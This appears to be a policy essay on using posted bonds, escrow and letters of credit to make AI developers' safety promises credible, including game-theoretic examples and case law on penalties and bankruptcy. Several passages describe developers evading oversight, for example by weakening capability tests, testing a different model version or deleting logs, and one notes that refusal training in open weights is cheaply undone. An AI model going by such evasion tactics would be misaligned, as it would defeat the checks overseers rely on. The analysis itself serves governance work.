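When a country makes a threat, it can show how much is at stake for it by spending money it can't recover. A country that values a disputed island at $10 billion may be willing to spend $5 billion mobilizing troops to get it, but one that values it at only $2 billion won't be, so the other side can infer from the spending that the country values the island highly. With a promise of restraint, the least trustworthy party may be willing to spend the most, because the party that most wants to break the promise may also have the most to gain from being believed.

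### Four kinds of costly signal

Of Fearon's two signals, a sunk cost comes at the start and doesn't depend on later conduct, while tied hands impose a future cost that does. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that timing and dependence on conduct can also combine in two other ways. An installment cost comes in the future, whatever the signaller does. A reducible cost comes at the start, but the signaller can offset it later by doing as it said.

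CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these four categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
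| Reducible cost | At the start | Yes | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

Tying one's hands makes a promise credible only if somebody will punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Investors might likewise forgive a developer whose shortcut had made them richer. A bond depends less on whether anyone is angry about the breach, because the holder already has the money.

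Real actions often combine several kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, where building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. He estimates the running cost at about $260 million a year for a single NATO base. An AI testing laboratory similarly costs money to build and then to staff and supply with computing power.

A signaller that relies on installment costs may later stop paying them. Quek notes that it may therefore also need tied hands to make the future payments believable. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a similar problem with AI companies' voluntary commitments to share information with the federal government. It expects these commitments to be insufficient as the costs of transparency rise.

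CSET's example of a reducible cost, spending on interpretable models, is less closely tied to keeping a promise than a bond is. A developer may earn back this money because engineers can find faults in interpretable models more easily, but it gets that benefit even if it breaks a promise about testing. Spending supports a promise only if the developer must keep the promise to get the money back, as with a refundable deposit.

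Prepaying for safety work can have a similar effect. Quek explains that a country that buys weapons early has already paid part of the cost of a war, which makes its threat to fight cheaper to carry out. Suppose a developer's tests will cost $100 million, and it pays an outside laboratory $60 million in advance with no refund. Skipping the tests now saves it only $40 million. If money is all it would save, and the chances of a correct and a false forfeiture are 0.6 and 0.05 as before, the bond it needs falls from $182 million to $73 million. So unrecoverable spending can help when it makes the promise cheaper to keep. But it doesn't shorten the tests, and time may be what the developer most wants to save.

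### Quek's experiments

Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and one of three amounts (0, 2 or 10), on a scale from costless to extremely costly. The sunk-cost group read that X had paid the amount and could not recover it, while the reducible-cost group read that X would get it back if it carried out the threat. Everyone then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

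| Average rating | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat more credible than no cost in every group except the one with installment costs, where the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 was not statistically significant. A low cost helped only if X could get it back. In the other groups, the low-cost threat was slightly less credible than the free one, but not significantly so. Quek's explanation is that a small payment can look half-hearted. The chance to recover the money may make a threat believable whatever the amount.

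This is encouraging for bonds, but the reducible cost looks more effective than tied hands partly because its ratings started lower. If Z stood firm, X faced the same final cost under either arrangement, which was nothing if it carried out the threat and the stated amount if it backed down. Yet when that amount was zero, people rated the tied-hands threat at 4.45 and the reducible-cost threat at 3.11, so the wording alone seems to have changed their answers a great deal. At the low cost, the two ratings were almost equal.

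Quek also suggests a psychological reason for preferring deposits. People tend to care more about recovering a loss than about making a gain of the same size, so a signaller may try harder to win back money it has already handed over. The experiments didn't test this, because they measured only what onlookers believed.

The onlookers also had nothing at stake when they judged the threat of war. In earlier games that Quek ran with real incentives, players with more reason to fight were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents backed down just as often without the signal. Even if high sunk costs do persuade people, they could help a developer that intends to cheat as well as an honest one, since both can pay them.

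### Why a reckless developer would pay as well

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are a poor way for a state to show that it is restrained. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because trust gives it the chance to exploit its power later. The aggressive state will therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would.

The same argument can apply to companies. Suppose a government will buy an AI system only from a developer it trusts to complete a set of tests. The contract is worth $100 million, and an untrusted developer earns nothing. One developer is cautious and fears an accident, so it values skipping the tests at −$50 million. Another is reckless and values skipping them at $400 million. The government can't tell the two apart.

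If a cautious developer and a reckless one each build an $80 million laboratory to win the government's trust, the cautious one keeps its promise and earns $20 million after paying for the laboratory. The reckless one could also keep its promise and earn $20 million, but it earns $420 million by cheating. A more expensive laboratory would not solve the problem, because it would deter the cautious developer first. That developer would pay at most $100 million to be trusted, while the reckless one would pay up to $500 million.

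Suppose the government instead asks for an $800 million bond, again with a 0.6 chance that a developer who violates the commitment forfeits it and a 0.05 chance that an honest developer wrongly does. An honest developer loses $40 million on average and a cheating one loses $480 million. The table compares the two arrangements, in millions of dollars.

| | Keeps the promise | Takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
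| Cautious developer, $80m sunk | 20 | −30 |
| Reckless developer, $80m sunk | 20 | 420 |
| Cautious developer, $800m bond | 60 | −430 |
| Reckless developer, $800m bond | 60 | 20 |

With the bond in place, the reckless developer does better by complying. The government still can't tell the two developers apart, since both post the bond, keep their promises and earn $60 million. A larger bond wouldn't change this, because the reckless developer can always earn what the cautious one earns by behaving the same way.

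A government should therefore not treat a posted bond as proof that a developer is trustworthy. If it relaxed its checks, and the chance that a violation led to forfeiture fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the reckless developer would expect to earn $100 million by cheating and still only $60 million by complying.

Patell and Guest find that a reducible cost can separate the two types if restraint itself costs the aggressive one enough. Suppose the tests would delay the reckless developer's main product and cost it $70 million. With a $900 million bond, it would lose $15 million by complying and $40 million by cheating, so it would give up the contract and earn nothing. The cautious developer would still earn $55 million, so its willingness to post the bond would now give the government evidence that it is cautious.

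Sunk costs can sometimes separate the cautious developer from the reckless one too. If the cautious developer expected decades of contracts worth $600 million, while the reckless one still expected only $500 million in all before being caught, a sunk cost of $550 million would deter only the reckless one. This is most plausible when shortcuts bring modest gains and honest business brings large ones. Patell and Guest worry about the opposite case, in which breaking the promise once could bring an enormous gain.

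*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies might show good intentions, lists "fakeability" among the problems of such signals, meaning how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. An expensive laboratory is hard to fake, but a developer could easily build one and then not act on its results.

### When the people in charge change

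Even perfect knowledge of a developer's present intentions may not be enough, because its leaders or their aims can change before it has to keep the promise. Patell and Guest show this with a short calculation about a state deciding whether to start a preventive war. The state should hold back only if the chance that its adversary turns aggressive is smaller than its loss from fighting now divided by its loss if the adversary later exploited its power.

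A rival deciding whether to rely on a developer's promise can make a similar calculation. In the opening example, the rival gained $300 million if it relied on the developer and the developer kept its word, and lost $400 million if the developer cheated. It should rely on the promise only if the chance of cheating is below about 43%. Suppose the rival knows that the developer's current managers are honest, but sees a 50% chance that a takeover will replace them with people who would cheat. It would then lose $50 million on average by relying on the promise, and no further evidence about the current managers could change that.

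A large enough bond would bind the new managers too. The cautious developer in the government example would post the $800 million to restrain its future managers, since its present ones would already lose money by taking the shortcut. The bond would cost the developer $40 million on average in false forfeitures, but without it the government might not award the contract.

The protection ends when the developer gets its money back. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state could attack as soon as it is repaid. They suggest postponing repayment until well after the state has reached a given level of AI development. Another option is for the state to pledge chips that it can keep using remotely, so that the holder can keep them indefinitely. Each extra year that a developer's cash stays on deposit protects against changes in management during that year, but also adds a year of costs.

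### What an honest developer loses

The carrying cost of a bond is the interest the developer pays to borrow the deposit, or the profit it could have made by investing its own money elsewhere, minus any interest the deposit earns, plus the fees of the holder and the adjudicator. If the developer borrows at 9%, earns 4% on the deposit and pays 1% in fees, its carrying cost is 6% a year.

In the two-developer race in the previous section, each developer with a $400 million bond earned $80 million by working safely, after allowing for false forfeitures. Without bonds, both took the shortcut and earned $20 million each. A year's carrying cost at 6% is $24 million, which leaves each developer $56 million, so both still gain from bonding. At 15%, the cost is $60 million, which leaves $20 million, the same as without bonds. A 6% rate would also eliminate the gain if the bonds had to stay in place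 for two and a half years and the payoffs didn't grow.

A rate of 15% is plausible for a developer that is short of money. If a $400 million deposit earns 4% and the same money would have earned 25% in a new data centre, the developer gives up 21% a year, or $84 million, and would lose $4 million overall by working safely. A government could reduce this cost by paying more interest on the deposits. The subsidy would not weaken the deterrent if the developer forfeited the interest along with the deposit.

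The carrying cost of a bond does not deter cheating, because the developer pays it whether or not it cheats. In Quek's terms, the bond is a reducible cost and its carrying cost is an installment cost.

These costs are one reason to invest in better detection, which allows a smaller bond. For a shortcut worth $200 million, the minimum bond was $364 million. False forfeitures and a 6% carrying cost would cost an honest developer about $40 million over a year. If better monitoring raised the chance that a violation led to forfeiture from 0.6 to 0.9, without causing more false forfeitures, a $235 million bond would be enough. The honest developer would then lose about $26 million, so the monitoring would pay for itself if it cost less than $14 million a year.

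But monitoring also has costs that cannot be recovered. A developer might have to install sealed cameras, tamper-proof cabinets or devices that record what its chips are doing, and much of this equipment could be useless outside the agreement. In the two-developer race, a $40 million installation on top of a 6% carrying cost would leave each developer with $16 million, less than the $20 million it would get by racing, so neither would sign.

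If they had already paid for the equipment, they would prefer to continue, because leaving would not recover the $40 million. Such costs therefore make an agreement harder to start than to maintain. They also let the other side demand better terms from whoever pays first, once the equipment is in place.

### Small and open-weight developers

A carrying cost of $24 million a year is about 0.05% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, but almost a quarter for one that takes in $100 million. The smaller company would probably also have to borrow at a higher rate. If its carrying cost were 12%, it would pay $48 million a year, or nearly half its revenue.

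A bond of the same size for everyone could therefore keep new companies out of the market. Established developers might support it for that reason, in which case their willingness to post it would be poor evidence of caution. Having fewer competitors might reduce the pressure to take shortcuts, but it would also give the remaining companies more power over customers and regulators.

If the trigger covered what users did with a model, an open-weight developer could also lose its bond because of strangers, long after it had done everything it promised. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. Patell and Guest note that people with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests.

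If this raised the chance of a false forfeiture to 0.4, the bond needed to deter a $200 million shortcut would cost an honest developer $400 million on average. The parties would also have no obvious date for returning the money, since nobody can recall published weights. They could avoid both problems by making forfeiture depend only on the developer's own conduct, such as whether it finished its tests before publication, but the bond would then give the developer no extra reason to worry about misuse after release.

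Developers may not have to lock up the whole sum themselves. A surety, usually an insurance company, can promise to pay if the developer forfeits the bond. The developer pays the surety an annual premium and must reimburse it after a forfeiture. At a premium of 2%, a $400 million bond would cost $8 million a year instead of $24 million. The surety would also have a reason to inspect the developer, and it could charge more if it found careless work. CNAS (2026) recommends helping AI insurance markets emerge because they could encourage more responsible behaviour.

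A surety is much less helpful to a developer with few assets. Suppose a company worth $100 million can gain $200 million from a shortcut. If it forfeits a $400 million bond, the surety pays the full amount but can recover only what the company has. If the surety can't reach the shortcut's profits, the company's owners lose at most $100 million and still gain at least $100 million overall. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, with the surety in the victim's place. A sensible surety would refuse the business or demand cash as security, and the company would again have to find money it doesn't have.

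Scaling each bond to what the developer could gain by breaking its promise also reduces the burden. With the same adjudicator as before, a bond of about $9 million is needed to deter a shortcut worth $5 million. Even at 12%, that bond costs only about $1.1 million a year.

The gain is hard to measure in a way that outsiders can check. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor guide for a start-up that is gambling on a large prize. If a shortcut gives the company a 10% chance of winning $1 billion, it needs a bond of about $182 million. The computing power it uses for training may be a better guide, although this measure will understate the gain for a company that has found a way to get the same results with less. A start-up that can't raise $182 million or find a surety would have to offer some other assurance, such as letting inspectors work on its premises, or its rivals would have little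 reason to rely on its promise.

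## What makes a posted asset enforceable?

A bond deters a shortcut only if the developer would lose the money for taking it. Suppose a developer posts the $364 million bond from the earlier example and promises a rival that it will release no model until an outside laboratory has completed an agreed list of tests. In return, the rival holds back its own release. If the developer releases early, it can argue that the product was not a new model or that the laboratory had finished the tests. It can drag out the case, go bankrupt before it ends, or persuade a judge that the forfeiture is an unlawful penalty. It can also keep its promise until it gets the bond back, then break it. Each of these possibilities lowers d, the chance that a violation costs the developer its bond.

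### Choosing the trigger

The agreement could make actual harm the trigger, so that the developer forfeits the bond if its model causes, say, more than $1 billion of damage. Outsiders can see a disaster without understanding the developer's tests. But disasters are rare even among careless developers. In the earlier example of a firm with a dangerous model, testing cut the chance of serious damage from 5% to 1%. If investigators traced every disaster to the right developer, a careless one would lose its bond 5% of the time and a careful one 1%. The gap between d and f would be only 0.04, so deterring a $200 million shortcut would take a $5 billion bond. A careful developer would lose $50 million on average through bad luck.

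Investigators would also struggle to establish whether an AI system caused the harm. If a criminal makes a weapon with some help from a chatbot, the adjudicator has to decide whether he would have succeeded without it. The best evidence is probably the chat logs, which the developer controls and could delete.

A breach of procedure is much easier to prove. In the example, the laboratory knows whether it has finished testing, the release is public, and the adjudicator mainly has to compare two dates. The adjudicator also needs proof that the released model is the one the laboratory tested. The laboratory can provide it by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

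The developer can still follow the agreement's wording while defeating its purpose. It might give the laboratory too little time or a weakened version of the model, or call an early release a "preview". It might use the untested model only inside the company, where a trigger that depends on release does not apply. If the agreement requires only that the tests take place, the developer can release a model that failed every test without losing the posted asset.

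A capability threshold is closer to the danger. The developer would forfeit the bond if its model could, for example, give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon and the promised safeguards were not in place. But only the developer and the people it gives access to can test for this before release, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A developer that wants a low score can use weak prompts, stop early or leave out tools that real users would have. A large forfeiture would add to the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

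| Trigger | Who can observe it | How the developer can escape | Evidence the adjudicator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Victims, investigators and the public | Deny that the model made the difference, or delete records | Proof of the damage and of the model's part in it |
| Breached procedure | The outside laboratory, and anyone who sees the release | Test a different version, rush the tests, or avoid a formal release | Dates, a signed report and a fingerprint of the model |
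| Crossed threshold without safeguards | The developer and testers with full access | Test weakly, or dispute what the score means | Results from an agreed method, the effort behind them, and expert judgment |

The parties can combine the last two triggers. An outside laboratory tests for the dangerous capability, and the developer loses the same amount for obstructing the tests as for releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, so it gains nothing by preventing a finding. A finding that the model is dangerous carries no financial penalty in itself, but the developer needs time to put the safeguards in place. That delay may still be expensive, so someone other than the developer should interpret the results.

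### Applying a clause to Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is a useful test case because the documents are public and readers still disagree about whether the company broke its promise. Suppose that in 2023 it had posted a bond with a clause saying it would forfeit the bond if it trained or deployed a model above a capability threshold without the safeguards in its safety policy.

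The rewrite would not have triggered the clause, because replacing a document is neither training nor deployment. If "its safety policy" meant whatever policy was in force, Anthropic could also have removed the obligation by deleting the text. To prevent this, the agreement would have to name the 2023 version of the policy or copy out its safeguards. Even then, Anthropic could have cited the policy's escape clause.

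The thresholds would have caused more trouble, because Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive. Anthropic would have kept its money if the holder had to prove that a model had crossed the threshold, but could have lost it all on the same evidence if Anthropic had to prove that the model had not. The burden of proof would have decided the case, and the sample clause does not assign it.

The rewrite would have cost the company its bond under a different clause, one that required forfeiture if the company withdrew or weakened any listed safeguard before 2028 without the adjudicator's consent. The adjudicator would only have had to compare the old and new texts. The clause allows changes with consent because some are improvements. An adjudicator could have approved clearer thresholds while refusing to let the company drop the pledge to stop.

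### Who decides, and on what evidence

Someone still has to apply the clause, and the developer will want that person to rule in its favour. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) criticises proposals for governments to license private organisations to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations as auditors, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of them. Under most of these plans, the developer would choose and pay its certifier, giving the certifier a financial reason to be lenient.

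AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. That is a good reason to use an insurer as an inspector before the contract begins. But if the insurer also decided whether a breach had occurred, it would have a financial incentive to find none.

For the bond in the example, the two companies could each choose one arbitrator, let those two choose a third, and pay the fees from a fund that both companies fill in advance. The arbitrators would also need access to records. Because the developer will withhold its logs if doing so would defeat a claim, the agreement can treat a refusal to produce them as proof of the breach. It should also postpone the bond's return while a claim is pending, so that the developer can't win by delaying the hearing past the return date.

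### Where the money sits

Four legal forms are common, and they differ mainly in who has the asset and what the holder must do to get it.

With a cash escrow, the developer hands over the money at the start, so the cash is there if it is owed, but the developer bears the full carrying cost. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for handling payments to AI agents, stresses that neither side can reach escrowed funds on its own. The escrow agent will therefore usually wait for joint instructions or a ruling from the arbitrators before releasing the money.

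A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the holder, and the developer must reimburse the bank. For US government contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.228-14 Irrevocable Letter of Credit* (2014) defines a version that neither the bank nor the contractor can revoke or condition. Under the regulation's *28.204-3 Irrevocable letter of credit*, the government can collect by presenting only the letter, any letter confirming it, and a written demand, and the bank does not check whether the contractor broke its contract.

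A surety bond usually requires proof of breach. The surety can raise most of the developer's defences, so the holder may have to win a case before it receives anything. The US Treasury also sets an underwriting limit for each surety. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a bond above that limit is acceptable only if other firms coinsure or reinsure the excess, so a $364 million bond might need several companies to cover it.

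A registered security interest lets the developer keep its equipment, shares or patents but gives the holder a publicly recorded right to seize and sell them if the developer fails to pay. This is only a small burden on the developer, because it can keep using the assets. But the holder has to find and seize them, their value may have fallen, and an earlier lender may have first claim. Chips lose value particularly quickly, and taking physical control of them creates further problems.

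| Form | What the holder has from the start | What it must do to be paid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash escrow | Money with a neutral agent | Obtain the developer's agreement or a ruling | Full carrying cost |
| Standby letter of credit | A bank's promise | Present a demand, plus any document the letter requires | Easy to claim wrongly, and may expire |
| Surety bond | An insurer's promise | Usually prove the breach | Slow, because the surety can contest the claim |
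| Registered security interest | A right over assets the developer keeps | Establish the debt, then seize and sell | Falling value and competing creditors |

Whether a bond is payable on demand or only on proof affects both of the adjudicator's error rates. For example, a letter of credit payable on demand might raise d, the chance that a developer who breaks its promise loses the bond, from 0.6 to 0.9, because the holder no longer has to win a case first. It might also raise f, the chance that an honest developer loses the bond, from 0.05 to 0.3, because the holder sometimes demands money it is not owed. The necessary bond would then fall slightly, from $364 million to $333 million, but the honest developer's average loss would rise from $18 million to $100 million. The holder could also use the threat of a demand to put pressure on the developer.

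A compromise is to require one extra document. The bank would pay the rival if the rival presented a certificate from the outside laboratory stating that the tests were unfinished on the day of release. The bank would check only that the certificate was genuine, so payment would still be quick, but the rival could not trigger it alone.

### If the developer goes bankrupt

A bond matters most when the developer has little else to lose, which is also when other creditors will be trying to seize the asset. If the developer has only signed a promise to pay $364 million, the rival must generally claim alongside the other unsecured creditors and may receive a small fraction of that sum.

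Escrowed cash is safer, but if the developer goes bankrupt, its creditors can still claim whatever the developer would have got back. Law Journal Newsletters' *Draw on Letter of Credit Has Same Effect As Cash Forfeiture* (2004) explains that under American law a bankrupt company's estate, the property its creditors share, includes any residual right to have funds returned. The creditors will therefore have good reason to argue that no breach occurred, because they would then receive the whole bond.

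A letter of credit largely avoids the argument over ownership, because the bank pays with its own money. Mondaq's *Exploring the Boundaries of the Independence Principle* says the automatic stay, the freeze on collecting from a bankrupt company, does not generally prevent the holder from drawing on the letter. In a case summarised by the International Chamber of Commerce, a bankruptcy court distinguished the letter and the money paid under it, which were outside the bankruptcy estate, from any collateral the debtor had given the bank.

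A party entitled to draw the money may not be entitled to keep it. In another case that the ICC summarises, a lender drew on a letter of credit and kept the whole sum. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled that the lender was not entitled to all of it and owed damages. The letter protected the lender's right to draw, but the underlying contract determined who was entitled to the money. A developer that cannot stop the bank from paying its rival can still sue the rival afterwards.

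The timing of the pledge also matters. Quimbee's *Kellogg v. Blue Quail Energy, Inc. (In re Compton Corp.)* describes an oil buyer that failed to pay $585,443.85 in April 1982, had its bank issue a letter of credit for the debt in May, and then went bankrupt. Bankruptcy trustees can undo some transfers that favour one existing creditor shortly before a bankruptcy. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In the Matter of Compton Corporation* (1988) held that the seller could have to repay part of what it had received, up to the value of the buyer's collateral that the bank had seized to cover the letter. A rival should therefore insist on the letter of credit before it holds back its own release. If it waits until the developer is in trouble, it may have to repay the money.

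Even with a registered security interest, other creditors could take the assets behind a bond if the parties chose its size purely to deter the developer. A Senate report reproduced in Justia's *2011 US Code* (2011) explains that a trustee in a liquidation may set aside a lien that secures a fine, penalty or forfeiture, except for any part that compensates the holder for an actual financial loss.

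### The rule against penalties

Even a solvent developer may be able to avoid forfeiture, because courts in common-law countries refuse to enforce some sums that the parties agreed on. The rule began with bonds. By the early sixteenth century, English creditors were taking bonds for much more than they stood to lose, and courts of equity limited the creditors' recovery to actual damages, interest and costs.

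American law still treats bonds in nearly the same way. Under section 356 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, parties may fix damages in advance if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. A penalty in a bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss caused by the breach.

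This conflicts with the deterrence condition, which sets the bond by the developer's gain from cheating and the chance of catching it (d). In the opening example, the rival lost $400 million if the developer cheated. If the bond goes to the rival and the rival can prove that loss, the $364 million bond is within the limit. But if d falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the developer has to post $571 million, and a court could refuse to enforce the $171 million above the rival's loss. The enforceable $400 million would make cheating only $140 million more expensive than honesty on average, so the developer would still gain $60 million from the $200 million shortcut. When the law caps the bond at the rival's loss, the parties have to improve their monitoring rather than raise the bond.

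A bond payable to a public body is at greater risk of being unenforceable, as the New York Court of Appeals' *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance* (1974) shows. Developers had finished six apartment buildings in Rye and needed certificates of occupancy. The city made them post a $100,000 bond to ensure they would complete another six. The developers agreed to pay $200 for each day after 1 April 1971 that those buildings remained unfinished, up to the full amount of the bond. After more than 500 days, the city sought the entire $100,000.

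The court refused to award the city the bond. The city had cited extra inspections, lost taxes and a breach of its limit on average building height. The court found the financial harm minimal or speculative and said the city's most serious disappointments could not be measured in money. An AI regulator could have the same difficulty. If a developer skips a promised test and nobody is hurt, the regulator has lost very little money, even though the public was exposed to a risk the test was meant to prevent.

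English law is more tolerant of clauses meant to deter breach. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the clause imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in performance. That interest may go beyond compensation, and a clause is not unlawful just because it aims to deter. If well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiated the terms, the court starts with a strong presumption that they judged them properly.

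The UK Supreme Court upheld both disputed clauses in the case. Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and then broken his promise not to compete with it. One clause deprived him of the last two instalments of the price, and the other allowed the buyer to purchase his remaining shares without paying for goodwill. In a second appeal decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed a car park's two-hour limit by almost an hour. It held that the operator and the landowners had a legitimate interest in running the car park efficiently, regardless of any loss that one late driver caused them.

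A rival that has delayed its own product has an obvious interest in the promised tests, so an English court might well enforce a bond larger than the loss the rival can prove. But if the bond is so large that it is a penalty, the court will refuse to enforce the clause at all rather than reduce the amount to the loss, and the holder will have to prove ordinary damages.

The English rule against penalties can apply even if the developer hands over the asset in advance. The UK Supreme Court wrote that a forfeited deposit can be a penalty, as can an obligation to transfer other assets, which would cover a promise to issue shares. It cited a Jamaican land sale in which the Privy Council struck down a 25% deposit because 10% was customary. AI safety bonds have no customary amount, so a judge would have little to compare the first one with.

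Careful drafting may avoid the English rule, which applies only to the consequences of breaking a contract. If the developer never promises to run the tests, and agrees only to pay $364 million if it releases a model without them, it does not strictly break the contract by releasing early and paying. The UK Supreme Court accepts this distinction, though it looks at the substance of a clause as well as its wording. The High Court of Australia has rejected the distinction and applies its own rule even where nobody has broken a contract. But this drafting also turns the promise into an option to skip the tests for $364 million, and the rival would find it harder to get a court order stopping the release.

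### Bonds required by statute

Legislation can remove most of this uncertainty. The New York Court of Appeals said in *City of Rye* that courts would undoubtedly have upheld a penalty if a statute had authorised it.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Clark v. Barnard* (1883) comes close to the situation of a bankrupt AI developer. Rhode Island's legislature allowed a railway company to extend its line only if it posted a $100,000 bond to finish the work before 1872. The company backed the bond with a $100,000 loan certificate from the City of Boston, which it left with the state treasurer. It never built the extension and went bankrupt. Its creditors' representatives tried to recover the certificate, but the court awarded the state the full sum without any proof of loss. The state's claim was backed by a statute, and its treasurer already held a valuable asset.

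If a violation is to forfeit the full amount of a bond, the legislature has to set that penalty by statute. In *United States v. Zerbey* (1926), a seller of alcohol during Prohibition had posted a $100,000 bond promising to obey all the relevant laws. The government accused him of selling liquor for drinking and failing to keep records, and demanded the whole amount. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the bond covered only the taxes, penalties and other liabilities he actually owed the government. Officials had written the form and set the amounts by regulation, and no statute had fixed the sum as a penalty. But in a customs case where Congress had set the bond at double the value of the goods, the Court awarded the full amount and said that courts could not reduce it.

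In New York, *Lyman v. Perlmutter* (1901) gave a reason for treating public bonds differently, which is that financial damage is usually a minor part of a breach that offends against public law or policy. That describes a skipped safety test well. But some statutes let courts award less than the full bond. Vermont Statutes Online's *Bonds chancered; assessment of damages* allows a court in a civil case to award only as much of a bond "as is equitably due". A law on AI safety bonds should therefore state the amount, or a formula for it, and say that the developer forfeits all of it on breach even if no one can prove a loss. Two companies cannot give themselves this protection by private agreement.

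### When does the developer get its money back?

Even if the developer never breaches and the bond survives every legal challenge, the agreement must have an end date, and the developer can plan around it. Like the aggressive state that Patell and Guest worry about, the developer can postpone a shortcut until the day after the bank returns its money.

With a calendar release, the developer gets its money back on a fixed date. This suits a promise with a natural end. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pre-training by at least six weeks would be easy to secure this way, because nothing remains to be enforced after the six weeks. With a continuing promise, such as never training above some threshold without safeguards, the developer could wait until it got its money back and then break the promise.

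The date must also allow for violations that are discovered late. If 60% of violations eventually lead to forfeiture, but half of those are discovered in the second year, a bond that ends after one year has a d of only 0.3. With f still at 0.05, the necessary bond rises from $364 million to $800 million. A letter of credit that expires too early has the same problem, so a rival can ask for a term that lets it draw the full amount into escrow if the developer fails to renew the letter.

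A milestone release ties repayment to an event. The bank might return the money once independent testers confirm that the safeguards work, or once the rival has a model of similar ability. The second milestone follows from Patell and Guest's point about states, that an adversary may need restraint to last only until the balance of power changes. But whoever controls the milestone can abuse it. A developer might rush the testers, or a rival might hide its progress to keep the developer's money locked up. A neutral party should therefore certify the event, and there should be a final date so that the money isn't locked up forever.

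Staged release reduces the carrying cost of a bond by returning it in parts. It is safe only if the gain from cheating falls at least as fast as the bond. Suppose the bank returns a quarter of the $364 million while the shortcut is still worth $200 million. The remaining $273 million deters only gains of up to $150 million, so the developer would profit from cheating. If rivals have caught up and the shortcut is worth only $100 million, the bank can safely return half. If the prize in the race is growing, the bond needs to grow too, so early repayment widens the shortfall.

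With an indefinite deposit, a developer cannot wait until its money is returned and then cheat. But because the developer never gets the money back, the threat of losing the deposit deters cheating only if the developer keeps receiving something from it, such as interest. At 4% interest, a permanent $364 million deposit pays about $14.6 million a year. A developer that discounts future income at 9% values those payments at only $162 million, so the deposit would have to be about $819 million to have the same effect as a $364 million bond that the developer expects to recover soon.

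A notice period is a workable compromise for a continuing promise. The developer can ask for its money back at any time but must wait two years and keep its promise throughout. The rival knows when the protection will end and can resume its own work before then. The developer can still break its promise after the two years, but by then the rival no longer needs to rely on it. The period must be longer than the rival needs to catch up, and nobody can be sure how long that is in a fast-moving industry.

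### What a smart contract can automate

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds digital assets and transfers them when certain conditions are met. It can carry out several of the steps above without a bank, such as refunding every deposit if one developer fails to post, counting the days of a notice period, and treating a missed payment as a breach. Nobody has to trust the holder to return the money, as long as the code is correct and no one can secretly change it.

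But the program cannot determine by itself whether a laboratory has really finished its tests. It needs information from an outside source, which programmers call an oracle and which can be a person, an institution or another computer system. In the standard for AI agents by Hua and colleagues, the software controls when money moves, but each important transfer depends on signals that others can audit. An evaluator or arbiter may have to check the work and settle disputes, and a designated human can sometimes authorise exceptions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists devices for enforcing commitments and systems for reporting incidents as separate pieces of infrastructure, and a safety bond would need both.

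A developer may also have a reason to bribe the oracle. If it faces the loss of $364 million, it would gain by paying a sole reporter anything less than that to stay silent. Using five reporters and requiring three to agree makes bribery harder and reduces honest mistakes. If each reporter wrongly alleges a breach 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least three will do so at once only about 0.9% of the time. If they all rely on the same log from the developer, one false entry can mislead all five, and the extra reporters add little protection.

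The program also needs a rule for what happens if the laboratory reports nothing. It could forfeit the bond unless the laboratory's signed certificate arrives before the release, so that the developer can't keep the bond by blocking the report. But an honest developer might then forfeit $364 million because the laboratory lost its signing key. If the program sends the money to a rival at once, the developer must sue to get it back, and the judge can apply the rule against penalties as if a bank had made the payment. A program that waits 30 days and lets arbitrators stop the transfer avoids some of these mistakes, but the developer can then try to persuade the arbitrators to stop it, as it could with an ordinary escrow.

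## Can computing power be the pledged asset?

A developer could pledge computing power ("compute") instead of cash. It needs compute to train and run its models and can't always replace it quickly. But people use "committed compute" for quite different arrangements, some of which give a rival no security.

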